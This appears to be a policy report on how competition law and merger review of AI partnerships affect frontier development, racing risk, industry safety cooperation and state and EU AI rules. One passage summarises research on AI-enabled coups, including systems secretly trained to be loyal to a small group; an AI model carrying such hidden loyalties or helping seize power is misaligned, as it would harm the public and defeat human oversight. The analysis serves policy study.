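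A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $170 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. The true price depends on the chip and the contract, but this estimate is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Many investors could pay for such a run without help from a cloud company.

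Most of the remaining compute goes to serving customers and running experiments. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models before finding one worth using in a large model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A supplier that limits compute can therefore slow a developer down even if the final training run uses little of it, because the developer would test fewer ideas and might have to choose between research and paying customers.

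It is possible to estimate the delay very roughly. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so that a developer needs only a sixth as much compute for the same result. If a developer lost a fraction *f* of its compute, and its algorithms kept improving at that rate, the time it would need to get back to the same capability is

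delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln 6

Losing a quarter of its compute would put a developer about two months behind, and losing half would put it four to five months behind. These figures are probably too low, because running fewer experiments would also slow the improvement in algorithms. If a developer lost half its compute and its algorithms then improved only fourfold a year, it would be about seven months behind after one year and fall further behind every year after that.

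### Reviews and release dates

A few months is a long time in AI development. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI took 15 months, long enough for a developer to release seven models at a rate of one important release every two months.

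The inquiry does not seem to have delayed OpenAI. While it was under way, OpenAI released GPT-4o, its first reasoning models and GPT-4.5, and Microsoft kept supplying compute and invested in OpenAI again in October 2024. A review slows development only if the developer has to wait for something it needs. An American waiting period of 30 days would rarely matter to a company with more than $100 billion in cash, but a wait of fifteen months could ruin a start-up that needed its first large investment.

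### Slower, faster or a change of leader

A serious delay to one developer need not delay the frontier by as much, since another developer may reach the same capability soon after the first would have. The frontier is delayed by either the leader's delay or the runner-up's lag, whichever is shorter. For example, if losing half its compute delays the leader by five months and the runner-up was one month behind, the frontier is delayed by one month and the runner-up reaches it first.

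The gaps between leading developers are currently small. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced it by 17 November. One index is an imperfect measure, and companies also have stronger models they have not released. But with several developers this close, a decision about one partnership would mostly change who leads.

The table sets out what seems most likely for different decisions.

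| Decision | Effect on the developer | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Partner must give 30 days' notice of new investments | Almost none | None |
| Authority blocks further investment in an established developer | Slightly more expensive capital | Little or none |
| Authority makes the partner sell its stake, and the partner then gives the developer's chip orders lower priority | A delay of some months | Probably a change of leader |
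| Authority ends exclusive supply of compute | More compute, if other suppliers have any | Somewhat faster, especially if the developer leads |
| Authority blocks the first large investment in a new developer | Smaller models, or failure | Slower only if that developer would have led |
| Several countries ban AI partnerships altogether | Slower progress for developers without their own compute | Probably a change of leader, to Google or another company that funds itself |

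The last case would come closest to slowing frontier development as a whole, but merger control does not cover the models and data centres that a company builds for itself. Alphabet raised $85 billion from investors in June 2026 for its AI infrastructure (Dina 2026, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*). If Google could no longer invest in Anthropic, it could spend more on Gemini, and might use chips it would otherwise have rented out. A ban could still slow progress if Google released models faster only because OpenAI and Anthropic were close behind.

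The effect on a new developer depends heavily on why it needs a partner. A developer with a better algorithm and modest plans could perhaps raise a few hundred million dollars from investment funds and train a model near the frontier, but it would struggle to serve millions of users without a large supplier of compute. An authority could let that supplier invest but forbid an exclusive deal, so the developer could buy from others as it grew. The supplier might then offer less money, though Amazon and Google both invested heavily in Anthropic without exclusivity.

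## Fewer or more frontier developers: concentration, racing and safety

An investment by a large supplier of compute can bring a new developer to the frontier, and a takeover can remove one. Competition authorities normally assume that customers are better off with more competitors. Researchers disagree about whether more frontier AI developers would also make the world safer. Some fear that a few companies with the strongest models would gain too much economic and political power, while others fear that many companies racing against each other would neglect safety.

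### Why the market may concentrate without mergers

Vipra and Korinek expected concentration at the frontier because a developer pays most of its costs before it has any users. If all developers together earn a yearly profit of *G* before paying for research and training, and each must spend *F* a year on research and training to stay at the frontier, then at most *G* / *F* developers can break even.

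Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is $60 billion and *F* is $10 billion, so that six developers can survive. If *F* then triples in a year while *G* doubles, only four can survive. After another such year, only two can. The true limit would be lower, because prices and profits fall when more companies compete.

Korinek and Vipra make this argument in words in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the successor to their 2023 paper. Rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. They think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason Inflection, Adept and Character.AI gave up their independence.

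A large user base gives a chatbot developer less of an advantage than it gives a social network or online marketplace. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Conversations provide training data, but they are not the main source of better models, and a developer that is behind can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the last. Habit probably matters more, since people tend to stay with the chatbot they already use.

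Using AI to develop AI may produce stronger feedback. A developer with better internal models can write code and run research faster, which helps it build the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could let the leader pull further ahead over time, unless progress becomes harder too quickly. When they wrote, Google had just announced that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, yet the top models remain close in capability. The feedback is therefore either weak so far or about equally strong at several companies.

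The argument from costs has also lost some force since 2023, because serving users is no longer cheap. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more computation per task than a simple chatbot. Anthropic's hurried purchases of short-term compute in 2026 are an example of these costs. If every new customer needs more chips, a large developer has less of a cost advantage over smaller rivals than a large search engine or software company would have over its own.

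### How many developers compete in late 2026

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it.

| Shares measured | Index | Equivalent number of equals |
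|---|---|---|
| Language-model services, by company, early 2023 | 4,558 | About 2 |
| Language-model services, by company, early 2026 | About 2,090 | About 5 |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | About 490 | About 20 |
| Frontier models released in 2026 up to July, by country | About 5,539 | About 2 |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that OpenAI's share of the services market fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. The paper describes the market as now "moderately concentrated". But since 2023 American merger guidelines have treated any market scoring above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as highly concentrated, and the four largest companies still had 81% of the services market.

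*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, uses a generous definition of the frontier and counts 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68. Counting releases also gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as ChatGPT.

The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Eight had a model that offered the best performance at its price, compared with two about three years earlier, and they typically kept that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. These are good signs of competition, but a cheap and fairly weak model can be the best at its price, so the count of eight overstates how many developers have the most capable models.

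About three companies lead frontier development. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three major suppliers of models to businesses. In November 2026, the same companies held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

The frontier has not become a monopoly, and customers have many more choices than in 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced a model better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could enter quickly at that time. It is less clear that a newcomer could do so now, because the necessary spending has grown so much.

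Today's competition could also be temporary. Korinek and Vipra compare it to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies accepted losses in the hope of dominating later. Most ran out of money, and the survivors raised their profits. The OECD also expects the risks from scarce inputs and vertical integration to grow, even though competition between models has been strong so far.

A merger could reduce the number of leading developers much faster than rising costs would. If Google took control of Anthropic, businesses would have two major suppliers instead of three. With hypothetical market shares of 20% and 25%, the combination would add 1,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The American merger guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. A minority stake without control adds nothing to the index as economists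 normally calculate it, so the usual statistics are little help in assessing AI partnerships.

### The danger of a few powerful developers

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines how a monopoly supplier of AI could affect the rest of the economy. In its model, businesses can replace some workers with AI. The supplier charges a fee for access and another for each unit of use, and a business adopts AI only if it would be no worse off after paying the fees.

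Suppose a business pays human workers $100 for a task that an AI supplier could do at a cost of $20. Competition between suppliers would push the price down towards $20, and the business's customers would eventually get most of the saving. A monopolist could charge $95. The business would still switch and the workers would still lose their jobs, but the business could pass on at most $5 to its customers, while the supplier would keep $75. If the supplier were foreign, most of that money would leave the country.

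Displaced workers may therefore have to accept lower wages elsewhere while the goods they buy hardly become cheaper. High access fees also keep some businesses from opening, so customers have less variety. Regulators could not solve the problem by capping only one of the fees, because the monopolist would raise the other.

The paper assumes that a monopolist exists and does not predict whether one will emerge, so it is good evidence about the consequences of market concentration but not about its likelihood. Athey and Scott Morton also note that open models and fast followers can limit a leader's prices, and that an authority might discourage innovation if it removes too much of the reward for building frontier models.

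The political danger of concentration is harder to model. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership, even by domestic companies, may give AI owners more political power and make them harder to tax. Korinek and Vipra go further, arguing that if AI could do any cognitive work, the companies controlling it could accumulate unprecedented power, and competition policy would become a check on that power as well as on prices.

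*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes the more extreme possibility that a small group could use AI to seize power illegally without broad support. People who seize power this way have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, but sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work. The danger is greater if one group has exclusive access to the strongest systems, or if someone has secretly trained those systems to be loyal to them.

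Keeping several developers at the frontier reduces the risk of exclusive access, because no company could then use a capability that all the others lack. It does little to prevent secret loyalties, which a developer could build into a model however many competitors it has. It limits developers' political influence only if their interests differ, since three companies that all want weaker rules can lobby for them together.

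If most businesses and public services in a concentrated market rely on one model, a single error or attack can affect them all at once. Having several independent models reduces this risk, though less so if their developers all train on similar data or run them on the same cloud services.

### The danger of a race

The opposing argument is that a developer under pressure from rivals will spend less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* is the standard simple model of this. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to be the first to build a transformative AI. The model has five quantities:

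- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When it is high, cutting safety helps a team very little.
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind if another team succeeds, and at 1 it minds as much as it would mind a disaster.

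Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams therefore choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case the cut has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

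*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose one fifth, which gives an 80% chance. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

In two other versions, teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. The percentages below follow from the paper's formulas.

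| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| No information, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Teams know only their own capability, *μ* = 4, *e* = 0.5 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Teams know everyone's capability, *μ* = 4, *e* = 0.5 | 12% | 17% | 27% |

Adding more teams usually increases the danger. But when teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones risk low safety. In this example, adding a third team slightly reduces the risk because a weak team is less likely to win. Adding more teams after that raises the risk again, because competition also makes every team less careful.

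When every developer's capability is public, a leader that is far ahead can take every precaution, but it takes more risk as the runner-up gets closer. This version probably fits frontier AI best, because developers can test each other's released models and compare benchmark scores. Those scores are now close, and in this version the leader takes the most risk when its lead is small.

The two arguments conflict most directly over the size of the lead. A developer with a large lead has time to be careful but also has exclusive access to the strongest AI. People who trust the leader, or expect the government to supervise it well, will worry more about the race, while others will want close competitors despite the pressure they create.

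### How far to trust the racing model

The percentages are illustrations, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real developers. The result also depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that one winner takes everything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all earn large revenues at the same time, so finishing second does not ruin any of them. The model would fit much better if the first developer to automate AI research could leave its competitors permanently behind.

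Precautions can attract customers as well as slow a developer down. Businesses want reliable models, and a developer whose AI leaks data or deletes files may lose customers. Competition can therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. It does much less to reduce dangers that fall mainly on people other than the customer, such as help with building weapons.

The model also leaves out governments, lawsuits and the chance to learn from smaller accidents, all of which could make teams more careful. On the other hand, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing team's AI could also cause one, extra teams would add danger even if no team neglected safety.

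There is reasonable evidence that developers race each other on release timing. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a competitor had taken first place in a popular ranking. It is much harder to show that such releases compromised safety, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company skipped or shortened.

A monopoly would not necessarily be slow or careful either. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that a dominant developer could use its profits to buy scarce chips and hire scarce engineers, and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner than several poorer competitors would. They still thought that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor.

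### What each argument implies for a partnership

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Competition authorities exist largely to prevent such mergers. The safety and competition arguments therefore support opposite decisions on some deals, but not all.

| Deal | To limit concentrated power | To limit racing |
|---|---|---|
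| A partner takes control of a leading developer and also builds frontier models itself | Block it | Allow it, if the two then work as one team |
| A partner buys a minority stake and both companies keep building models | Allow it, unless the terms restrict the developer or its rivals | Unclear |
| A partner makes the first large investment in a new frontier developer | Allow it, but without exclusivity | Block it, because it adds a competitor |
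| A large developer hires away the team of a promising rival | Block it | Allow it |

The minority stake is the most common case and the hardest to judge. Google would share in the profits if Anthropic won, so it has less reason to take risks to prevent that, which means lower enmity (*e*) in the model. With two teams, no information and *μ* at 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.8 reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to 37.5%. But Anthropic owns no part of Google, so its enmity need not change. Each company may also learn more about the other's progress through the partnership, and in the model extra information tends to increase risk.

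An authority could not openly follow the advice in the last column, because the test in British and American merger law is whether a deal lessens competition. A partnership that creates a new frontier developer plainly does not. Merging companies could claim that their merger would slow the race, but the authority would then have to count a loss of competition as a benefit. Governments have other powers to deal with dangers to national security.

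For most partnerships, the open-field argument seems the better guide to merger policy. It supports keeping independent developers apart when they are already close to the frontier, without requiring an authority to stop new developers from starting. The racing argument is still important, but merger control is a poor way to act on it. Blocking Google's minority stake in Anthropic, for example, would leave the number of teams unchanged and probably give them fewer shared interests.

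### Why competition law restricts a joint slowdown

Developers could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together. If they belonged to one company, they could do this without breaking competition law. The US Supreme Court decided in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot illegally conspire with each other, so Google is free to delay a Gemini model. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their models, that would be an agreement between competitors, which section 1 of the Sherman Act may prohibit.

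To customers, such an agreement can look much like a cartel. The companies keep charging for their models but spend less on improving them, and none fears losing customers to a better product. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, holding that Congress must decide whether competition itself is desirable.

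This problem became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) recounts that Amodei argued for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. According to Stan, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

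Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The four consumers who sued on 18 September rely on this sequence, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

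Such open statements are unusual in cartel cases, where plaintiffs often have to infer an agreement from how companies behave. But several executives can support a slower pace without promising each other anything. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that anyone slowed down, since Google and Anthropic both released new frontier models within two months of the filing. The case is at an early stage, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether it can proceed.

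Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. If a request for legal permission is treated as evidence of guilt, a cautious company may not ask, and may then avoid discussions that would have been lawful.

### What developers can already do together

American law does not ban all cooperation between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms that cooperation between frontier labs could take, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing compute for safety work, setting common standards and pausing development.

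Frontier developers already cooperate on some safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, funds safety research and has an agreement between its members to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025.

Joint testing and accident reports are probably the legally safest forms of cooperation, as long as the companies share only the information they need. A warning that a certain attack gets past a model's safeguards helps everyone and reveals little about business plans. Discussing when each company will release its next model is much riskier, because it could help them avoid competing. Shared standards fall in between, since incumbents could write requirements that only they can afford to meet.

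A pause is the most difficult case, because it directly restricts what the companies produce. It would be easier to defend if it were short and began only when a model failed a published test for a specific danger. An open-ended promise to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to distinguish from a cartel.

Vipra and Korinek warned that developers which evaluate each other's models as part of joint safety work could agree to be lenient. Using independent evaluators, or having a government official attend the discussions, would reduce that risk and make it easier to show later what the companies had discussed.

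Companies have less official advice on these questions than they used to. In 2000 the FTC and the Department of Justice issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which accepted that it can benefit consumers, but the agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation the same year. Felstead notes that uncertainty can deter useful cooperation even when companies have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

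### Guidance, an exemption or public rules

The Trump administration has been hostile to a general exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" means building protection against competitors. This request is much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

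The administration's suspicion is reasonable, because companies that already lead would benefit if everyone agreed to spend less on catching up. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself, but agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

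The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Britain's CMA took a similar approach to environmental agreements between competitors in 2023, when it published guidance and said it would not take action against agreements that clearly followed it.

Officials can issue guidance quickly and revise it as they learn more, but in the United States it does not bind private plaintiffs. Even if the Department of Justice tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, consumers could still sue over it and ask for triple damages.

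Felstead suggests that Congress could build on existing laws about joint research and information sharing. One such law, from 1984, makes courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. It also limits damages to actual losses if the companies have notified the government. A similar law for safety testing would protect useful work without allowing developers to agree on how fast to develop AI.

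None of these options makes a voluntary slowdown easy to sustain. Each developer would still gain by breaking the agreement, and with more developers there are more chances that one will. An American waiver would not bind Chinese developers, which released nearly half of the frontier models in 2025 by the count above. A merger authority that keeps the market open to more developers therefore makes voluntary restraint harder, and competition law limits the agreements that might offset this effect.

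Public rules avoid much of this problem. A legal requirement binds every developer it covers, so a company that obeys does not have to trust its competitors to do the same. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because American courts have protected joint petitions to government from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the proposed law would reduce competition.

The racing model shows why a common minimum level of safety could matter more than the number of developers. With *μ* and *e* at 1 and no information about capability, a rule requiring every team to keep *s* at 0.9 or higher would reduce the chance of disaster to 10%, whether there were two teams or five. Real regulators cannot measure safety so precisely, and a weak or badly enforced minimum would achieve much less. A country's rules also don't bind foreign developers unless they want to sell their models there.

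## How a competition decision reaches AI regulation

A merger decision might affect AI rules by changing which companies they cover, giving regulators new evidence or influencing politicians, although merger control cannot itself set a minimum level of safety for every developer, whoever owns it, as public rules can. The law provides for few of these effects. None of the reviews of Microsoft's, Amazon's, Google's or Nvidia's AI deals appears to have changed a frontier AI rule, so claims about such effects are mostly conjecture.

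### Control of a developer under California's SB 53

The most direct legal link is in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a "frontier model", defined as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), this is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A cloud company is an affiliate if it controls the developer.

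A start-up with $40 million of revenue that has trained a frontier model has only the duties in the left column if it is independent. If Amazon controlled it, Amazon's revenue would be added to its own, and the start-up would also have the duties in the right column.

| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model, and how far outside evaluators were involved |
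| Report critical safety incidents | Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Do not punish employees who report serious dangers | Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company |

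A competition authority's finding would not settle whether Amazon controlled the start-up under SB 53. California's attorney general enforces that law, and a court would have to decide what "control" means, because the law does not define it. American securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means. A Californian court would probably start from a similar definition.

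Material influence in UK law falls well short of what the American definition of an affiliate requires, so the CMA's finding that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI would not have made Microsoft an affiliate. De facto control is much closer to the American definition. A finding that Microsoft had de facto control could have been useful evidence, though it would not have bound an American court.

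The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes affiliates as "potentially including major investors," but that is true only of investors with control. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so to treat them as affiliates, the attorney general would have to argue that their compute contracts let them direct Anthropic's policies. The question makes no practical difference for Anthropic and OpenAI, because each earns far more than the $500 million threshold by itself.

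A merger remedy could reduce a developer's safety duties. If an authority made a cloud company give up control of a start-up, the cloud company's revenue would stop counting toward the start-up's total, perhaps from the next year. The start-up could then keep training the same models with fewer obligations. This would rarely happen, because a developer that can afford such a large training run will often have high revenue already. It could happen to a start-up that has raised a lot of money but has few customers.

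The law also places its duties on whoever trained the model. A start-up would therefore still have to report incidents after a licence-and-hire deal, even though most of the people who understand the model would work elsewhere.

### Ownership under New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and it defines affiliates in the same words. A finding of control would therefore have about the same effect in New York as in California.

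Under the text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer must also file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. The law refers to an "interest" rather than votes, so non-voting shares appear to count. A private developer with OpenAI's reported shareholders would have to list Microsoft, which has about 27%, and possibly Amazon, which has roughly 5%.

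A publicly traded developer only has to list owners of 50% or more, so Anthropic would not have to name Amazon or Google, though its prospectus already names both.

Developers must file a new statement when the ownership of a frontier model changes or other information in the statement changes materially. An order to sell a large stake would therefore probably lead to a new statement, but not to new safety tests. The disclosure may help competition authorities more than their decisions help New York. It covers non-voting stakes, which companies do not have to report under American merger law, and competition authorities could learn about them if New York shared the list.

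### Powerful models below the compute threshold

Ownership matters under either state law only if the developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models are below that threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that SB 53 also counts. A commenter there infers that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded the threshold.

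If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, because one frontier model is enough to qualify. But it has to publish risk summaries only for its frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations needs none, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its main models anyway, but a less careful company could stop training just below the threshold.

Better algorithms make this problem worse. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

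A competition authority could affect whether a developer crosses the threshold, because partners supply compute. If an authority blocked a start-up's first large investment, the start-up might train a smaller model and fall outside both state laws. More developers might cross the threshold if an authority made chips easier to obtain. No authority is known to have considered either effect.

Both states expect to revise their rules. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, including "large frontier developer", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's office must report yearly starting in 2028 and include any changes it recommends. A competition authority's published findings about who controls whom, or who has enough chips, could inform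 those reviews.

Competition has so far played little part in the reasoning behind SB 53. In its findings, the legislature mentions competition only as something that greater transparency can advance. It attributes the principles in those findings to a state working group on frontier models and mentions no merger inquiry.

### Who counts as a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act depends even less on ownership. It regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Even if the European Commission had found that Microsoft had decisive influence over OpenAI, OpenAI would still have been the provider of its models.

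Branding and licensing matter more in determining which company is the provider. A cloud company could become the provider if it commissioned a model from its partner and sold it under its own name, or if it heavily modified the developer's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A partner with access to a developer's model could reach that level whether or not it controlled the developer.

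The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute because of their abilities or reach. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. The EU rules therefore probably cover many models that the two state laws do not.

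Control might matter when the Commission sets a fine. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €1 billion, that would be €30 million. If the developer belonged to a group with turnover of €500 billion and the Commission could count all of it, as it does in competition cases, the maximum would be €15 billion. But the act refers to the provider's turnover, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could count the group's.

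### Evidence from competition inquiries

Competition authorities can compel companies to hand over contracts and internal messages. Some of this material could help people who write AI rules, for example by showing which companies can use a developer's source code. But confidentiality laws limit who else may see the material.

| Source of the evidence | Who else may normally receive confidential material |
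|---|---|
| CMA merger inquiry | Public bodies that need it for certain functions listed in law, or anyone the company agrees to |
| US merger filing | Congress, and a court or tribunal hearing a related case |
| FTC study of an industry | Congress, and law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential |
| European Commission merger case | National competition authorities, for the purposes of that case |

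In Britain, unlawfully disclosing merger evidence is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, does not clearly qualify to receive such evidence, because ministers set it up inside a department and not through an act of Parliament. The CMA might be able to consult the institute as part of an inquiry, but that is different from giving it documents to use in its own work.

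American states face a similar obstacle. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not give companies' merger filings to state attorneys general. California's attorney general would therefore normally need a developer's permission to use such a filing in a case under SB 53.

The European Commission enforces both merger law and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it may use evidence obtained in a merger case only for that case. To use the same documents, its AI officials would have to request them again under the AI Act. They have the power to do that, and they could work out what to ask for from the published merger decision.

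Anyone can use published findings, and legislators have cited competition reports in other fields. But companies can usually keep the most sensitive details out of the public version, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in the CMA's decision.

Voluntary access has the opposite problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators saw confidential evidence and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

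A competition authority could have demanded such documents without Anthropic's permission, but only for a competition purpose. Its officials would also have looked for different information. The FTC's study of AI partnerships examined business terms, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Why merger conditions rarely include safety duties

A merger remedy has to address the loss of competition that the authority found. If a cloud company's purchase of a developer would harm rival clouds, the CMA can make the company keep supplying those rivals. It cannot use the same case to make the developer test its models for dangerous biological knowledge, because the tests would not help those rivals.

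The journalist Turner gave an example of this limit in an article on the merger of two British mobile networks, Vodafone and Three. The CMA could not consider how the merger might affect access to personal data, and national security was a matter for the government. American courts apply a similar principle. Judge Mehta refused to make Google report its AI investments partly because the requirement had little to do with Google's offence.

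Safety could still matter in a merger case as part of product quality. If two developers competed to make their models more reliable, their merger could weaken that rivalry and leave customers with worse products. The competition authority could block the merger for this reason, but it would normally try to preserve the competition rather than write a safety standard to replace it.

According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, the CMA works closely with other regulators when a merger raises questions in their field. For example, an AI specialist could advise it on how long it takes to move a model to different chips. That advice would help the CMA judge harm to competition, but would not let it enforce safety rules.

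### Public-interest and national-security powers

British ministers have broader powers. Under section 42 of the Enterprise Act 2002, a minister can issue a public interest intervention notice. According to Wiggin's *Press Ownership*, when the owner of the Daily Mail wanted to buy the Telegraph, such a notice required the CMA and the media regulator Ofcom to investigate and report before the minister could decide. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the minister called her role "quasi-judicial", meaning she had to follow a fair procedure and could not simply do what was popular.

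The permitted grounds cover the media, the stability of the financial system and the ability to fight public health emergencies. AI safety is not on the list, but ministers can add to it with Parliament's approval. In 2008 they added financial stability so that Lloyds TSB could buy HBOS during the banking crisis, despite the competition authority's concerns.

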